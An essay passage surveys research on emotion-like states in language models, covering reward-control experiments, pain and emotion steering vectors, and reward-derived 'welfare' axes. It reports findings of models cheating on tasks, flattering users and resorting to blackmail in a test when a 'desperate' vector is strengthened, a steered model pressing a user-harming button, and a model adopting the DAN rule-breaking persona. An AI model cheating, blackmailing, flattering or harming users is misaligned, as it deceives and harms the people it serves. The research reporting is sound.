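A better experiment would change what happens to a model without describing any emotion to it. Schulz did this in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, which adapts the paired-dog design. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a text game in which it answered A or B twice. In the first experiment, one copy in each pair usually earned a reward for answering B and then A, while the other copy received the same rewards whatever it answered.

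The copies with control later learned a new task faster, but they had also practised different answers from their twins. Over eight pairs, they gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while their twins gave it in 634. Schulz then trained further copies on the same answers without the rewards, and these copies gained most of the same advantage. The second experiment therefore used answers written in advance, so that both copies in each of sixteen pairs trained on identical answers in the same order. Both received two rewards in every eight games. For one copy the rewards always followed B and then A, and for the other they followed no rule. Both then learned an unfamiliar game with three options and three turns. In all sixteen pairs, the copy whose rewards followed the rule learned faster. Its chance of giving the correct sequence rose by an average of 8.7 percentage points more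 than its twin's over the first eight steps of training.

Both copies read the same text, and none of it mentioned helplessness or control, so a story learned in training seems unlikely to explain the difference. Schulz did not run a told copy to check this. Another possible explanation is that consistent rewards push a network in one direction while random ones push it back and forth. Schulz leaves open whether that alone makes later learning faster.

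The result also differs from learned helplessness. The dogs without control did worse than dogs that had received no shocks. In Schulz's first experiment, lacking control did little or no harm, and most of the difference came from a benefit to the copies that had control. The best-controlled result in a language model shows that an agent's history can change how it learns, but the change does not match the human fault that inspired the experiment.

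Experimenters can also intervene inside the network. In 2026 Honarmand and colleagues did this to induce a loss of interest in reward, a common symptom of depression. The text the model reads can stay the same, so the symptom can't be an extrapolation from that text. But the intervention is often a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern added to the network's activity and usually computed from writing about the intended state. Schulz and Scheuber point out that human text can therefore still supply the content of the symptom.

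Experiments on pain have run into related problems. *The Pain Axis* (2026) added a "pain" vector to three Qwen models and offered them buttons, some of which had a drawback. The models normally answered that an AI does not feel pain, so the researchers first trained them not to say this, which may also have changed how they behaved under the vector. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which examines a button task of this kind, notes that later versions of the original work found that the models' choices did not depend on whether a button brought relief. A model under the vector sometimes pressed a button that harmed the user, which it never did without an added vector. But if pressing doesn't depend on relief, the vector has disrupted the model's choices without giving it a drive to escape pain.

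The same follow-up compared what models reported with what they did. After pressing a harmful button, a model named pain in 5.8 percent of trials with the vector applied. When it read the same transcripts without the vector, it named pain in 15.2 percent. Its reports seem to have come more from the transcript than from the state. In conversations from *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), one model sometimes used a tool to apply a positive vector to itself again, although it frequently denied having any inner experience. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence for or against such a state.

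### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

The most detailed work of this kind is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose 171 emotions and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters feeling each one. For each emotion, they averaged the network's activity over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, such as "afraid" or "desperate".

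These vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller for a bad back, for instance, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed how strongly the vectors were active. They also affect what the model prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity a score like a chess player's rating. On the usual rating scale, the chance of choosing activity A over activity B is

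$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

where *E<sub>A</sub>* and *E<sub>B</sub>* are the two scores. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 on average, enough to turn an even choice into one that goes its way 77 percent of the time. The "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303, which would reduce an even chance to about 15 percent.

The vectors also influence how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks or resorts to blackmail in a test scenario. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment by neuroscientists, highlights a test in which the model began to cheat when the researchers strengthened its "desperate" vector. The blackmail test used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and according to The Decoder, Anthropic says the released version rarely behaves this way. Still, these results show that the model has an internal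 representation of desperation that affects more than its wording, since strengthening it makes the model act more as a desperate person might.

That shows a similarity in function more than in mechanism. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity in the network that holds the Assistant's mood. The vectors track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, including other people's emotions, and the model can recover an earlier one from the text it has already read. In Baratta and colleagues' rats, by contrast, the after-effects of shock lasted as long as certain neurons stayed oversensitive. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that human emotions do not seem to have one consistent brain pattern each, and that they reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. Claude's vectors change what it writes but do not appear to have these wider effects.

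*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* reports that Google's Gemma 3 acts increasingly frustrated and distressed when users reject its answers several times in a row. This frustration may last through the conversation without being stored in the network, because the rejections remain in the text that the model reads before each reply. If so, starting a new conversation would remove it completely, which rarely happens with a person's frustration.

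### Rewards that draw on text

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* gives a reason to doubt that a reward containing no emotional words affects only the task it is for. The researchers trained language models in a maze made of emoji chosen for having no particular emotional meaning. Reaching a ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a punishment, and reaching a receipt did neither. They then built one vector from moves that led to the reward and another from moves that led to the punishment.

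The two vectors were nearly opposites. Outside the maze, adding the punishment vector made a model describe itself more negatively, refuse more requests, express more uncertainty and keep going back over its own work. The vector also lined up with negative emotions. These effects persisted when the researchers swapped the emoji, so they did not depend on negative associations with the card index emoji.

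The vectors had the same effects in models that had never been trained on the maze. *How's it going?*, a summary by one of the researchers, reports that this was true even of a model that had only learned to predict text. Learning from text had apparently already given the network a general representation of things going well or badly, and reward training made use of it. This helps explain how both sources could act at once. A developer who penalises a language model for failing at a programming task might also make it more hesitant and downcast in other contexts, even if that training included no text about despair.

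An agent raised without text would have no such scale. It would need some estimate of how well it was doing, like the values stored in reinforcement learning, and punishment would lower that estimate. But a low estimate would lead it to refuse requests or speak badly of itself only if its own history had linked them.

### Inherited faults or a character's faults

There are two main explanations for how human faults get into language models. One is that a model inherits them by imitation. To predict what a panicking or gambling person will write next, the network learns something that works partly like panic or loss-chasing, and this then affects its own decisions. The other is that the faults belong to a character the model writes. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's novel, and a novelist can write a jealous husband without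 being jealous.

An inherited fault should appear in every role the model plays, whereas a fault of the character should disappear when the model plays somebody calmer. GPT-4o's more peaceful behaviour as a "player" fits the second account, although that result comes from very few trials. An experiment that Schulz and Scheuber describe also fits it. After researchers rewarded a model for giving incorrect advice, its written reasoning mentioned characters such as DAN more often. DAN is a persona that users invented to get chatbots to drop their safety rules, so the rewards seem to have led the model to play a rule-breaking character from its training text.

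Other results fit the inheritance account better. The emotion vectors respond to the feelings of users and fictional people as well as the Assistant's, and the good-or-bad scale from the maze experiment exists before anyone trains the model to be an Assistant. I suspect both accounts are partly right. The network inherits general representations of emotions, and the character it is playing largely determines when they affect its behavior. Cheating can still do harm when the model is playing a desperate character.

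On either account, the human likeness comes from human writing. A mind raised only in simulation would have no human behaviour to imitate and no human characters to play, so a chatbot's panic is poor evidence that such a mind would panic. Language models placed in a simulated society, like the hunter-gatherers of Zhou and colleagues, are poor evidence too, because they learned about jealousy and revenge from human text before the simulation began. If Cannell's virtual people ever read human novels, they could also pick up human faults from them.

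AIs raised in a simulated world might also write their own stories and records. A later generation that learned from these could inherit its ancestors' fears without having lived through what caused them, and could imitate the heroes and villains in the stories. Those fears would be more or less human depending on what the first generation was like.

Of these results, Schulz's effect of control is the most likely to carry over to an AI raised in a simulated world, because it seems to come from learning by reward and not from anything the model read. Repeating the experiment on a learner that has never seen language would test this.
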